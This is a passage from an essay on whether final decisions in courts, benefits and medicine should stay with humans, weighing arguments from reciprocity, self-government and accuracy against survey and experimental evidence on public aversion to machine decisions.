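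Human judges don't always fit this ideal. A judge with a secure salary will probably never depend on unemployment benefit, and one who is a citizen won't face deportation. If the ideal requires a real risk of changing places, many human judges don't meet it. If it requires only that the roles could in theory be reversed, it is hard to see how it would make a judge more careful or sympathetic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that equal status is what matters, since the same criminal law binds the judge and the defendant. Reciprocity would then have value even if it improved no decisions, but its defenders would have to say how many worse decisions it justifies.

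This argument requires a person who considers each case, because a court official who approved a thousand machine verdicts a day would not be passing judgment on anyone, even though that official could also become a defendant. It therefore limits how many machines one person can supervise wherever it applies, though it applies to far fewer decisions than the argument from individual justice. It is most convincing for criminal verdicts and sentences, in which a community condemns one of its members. A radiologist who reads a mammogram isn't condemning anyone, and it doesn't seem to matter whether the radiologist could also be a patient. The same is true of a remote assistant who helps a taxi past a closed road.

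### Self-government

The political philosopher David Estlund argued against government by experts on the grounds that making good decisions does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. In 2016, John Danaher applied this idea to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* ("algocracy" means rule by algorithm). He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can take part in the process and understand it. Relying on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even where it produces better results. He considers limiting the use of algorithms and helping people keep up with them, but doubts that either would work without giving up much of what we value.

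Most citizens don't take part in individual court rulings or tax assessments now, and many couldn't explain how officials reach them. They have influence mainly through elections and public debate about the rules. A legislature could authorise an algorithm the way it authorises a tax office, and a published formula could be easier to understand than a judge's intuition. Danaher's worry is more serious if officials come to depend on systems they can't evaluate. Parliament might then formally approve each new system while nobody in government could say what the alternative would be.

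One person overseeing thousands of cases can be compatible with self-government, as long as the public and its representatives can understand, change and reject the system. The number of skilled people this takes depends mainly on how many different systems the state uses and how often they change, so doubling the number of benefit claims would not double the number of people needed. Having an official sign every decision does little for self-government if that official can't change the rule being applied.

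### The case for accepting machine decisions

In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that if a machine's written opinions persuade us as well as a good judge's do, we should accept it as a judge. We can't look inside a human judge's head, so we evaluate judges by the reasons they give. He proposes a test in which evaluators compare the work of humans and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

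Persuasive opinions may still be wrong. A language model can write a fluent argument for either side, and the invented citations in the Quebec arbitration award show that a signed decision can look sound until someone checks it. Volokh can reply that human judges also write persuasive opinions for bad rulings, and that expert evaluators can check the citations and look for weak reasoning. Volokh's test suits appeals, where the facts are mostly settled, better than trials, where somebody has to decide which witness to believe. If passing it is enough, people only have to evaluate samples and perhaps hear appeals, so one person can supervise far more machines.

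Aziz Huq, another law professor, looked for a general justification for a right to a human decision and didn't find one. His 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on others. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually protect people better. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk of offending go on to offend.

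Checking calibration takes people far less time than deciding every case. A random sample of 1,000 people with a score of 20 per cent gives the true rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, whether the system has scored ten thousand people or ten million. But a court can't observe how the people it jails would have behaved, which makes the check harder. A score can also be perfectly calibrated without telling defendants apart. If a fifth of all defendants offend, a score that gives every defendant a risk of 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated. Huq's right would therefore also need some measure of how well the score distinguishes between people.

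Anyone who insists on a human decision must also justify it to the people harmed if the human decides worse. Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, and its staff get 5 per cent wrong while a machine would get 3 per cent wrong. Keeping the decisions human then means 2,000 more mistakes a year. If each mistake costs the claimant $5,000, the total is $10 million, or an average of $100 per claim, not counting the cost of the staff. Some claimants might think a human decision is worth $100, but the loss isn't shared equally, because 2,000 people lose $5,000 each and most lose nothing.

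The agency could reduce this unfairness by letting each claimant choose between a person and the machine. Those who chose a person would accept the higher risk of a mistake for themselves. This doesn't work as well in criminal justice, where a mistake may harm others. When a judge releases someone whom an algorithm would rightly have jailed, the victims had no say in whether that defendant deserved a human decision.

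### What people say they want

In surveys, most people object to machines making final decisions. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022. It found that 71 per cent opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7 per cent were in favour. Only 41 per cent opposed letting it review job applications, while 28 per cent were in favour. Sixty per cent also said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment.

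Survey answers depend on what people think the machine will do. When Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Yet about 70 per cent thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims. That role could mean flagging claims for an official to investigate, or issuing findings of fraud without human review, as Michigan's MiDAS system did. Many of the same people would presumably have opposed the second use.

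British surveys suggest that many people would accept safeguards that don't require a person to decide every case, and that could still let one person supervise many machines. In a survey published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59 per cent said a clear procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable. In the institutes' 2025 survey of 3,513 people, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would.

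### Accuracy and a hearing

People may prefer a human because they expect the machine to make more mistakes. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested this in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by offering more than 200 business students a free stress assessment. Some students learned that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would, with the same stated accuracy of 82 to 85 per cent. Of those offered the doctor, 40 per cent signed up, compared with 26 per cent of those offered the computer. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to about 25 percentage points.

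In further experiments, people cared less about differences in accuracy when the provider was a machine. The researchers trace the resistance largely to a fear that the machine would ignore what was unusual about the patient. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised or had the AI only support a doctor's decision. That fear resembles the argument from individual justice, but the experiments measured a belief about machines, which might be wrong, and care described as personalised isn't necessarily so.

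*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a 2018 paper by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies of driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making moral decisions, including life-and-death ones, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the decision had a good outcome. Limiting the machine to advice and describing it as more expert showed some promise, but neither reliably removed the objection.

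*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, a 2022 article by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than similar proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret, and participants rated some proceedings before an AI judge as no less fair than some before a human. They seemed to favor human judges mainly because they believed that human judges were more accurate and considered the case more fully.

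This suggests that people might get much of what they want from a human judge without having one. A machine could hear everyone at length without using any human time. But the experiments used short written descriptions of hearings, so participants did not have to explain a missed court date to a machine with their liberty at stake.

### Why acceptance is not justification

People's behaviour can differ from their stated opinions. Passengers ride in driverless taxis, and patients in Utah pay to have an AI handle a prescription renewal. This is weak evidence about courts, because those customers chose the service and a defendant usually can't choose the judge. Opinions may also change in either direction as people gain experience with machines.

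Survey questions also tend to compare "a human" with "AI" without saying how much work the human does. Someone who asks for a doctor to make the final decision probably imagines one who reads the file. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would technically satisfy that request, but without the review that person expected. A more useful survey would tell respondents the error rates and the minutes of human attention per case, then ask how many extra mistakes they would accept in exchange for more human attention.

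Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a human ought to make the final decision. A majority may accept a procedure that treats a minority unjustly, or reject a fair one because it is unfamiliar. Public opinion matters in practice because people are more willing to obey decisions they regard as fair. But an agency that aims only to raise its fairness ratings could do so with software that sounds attentive and does not use what the applicant told it.
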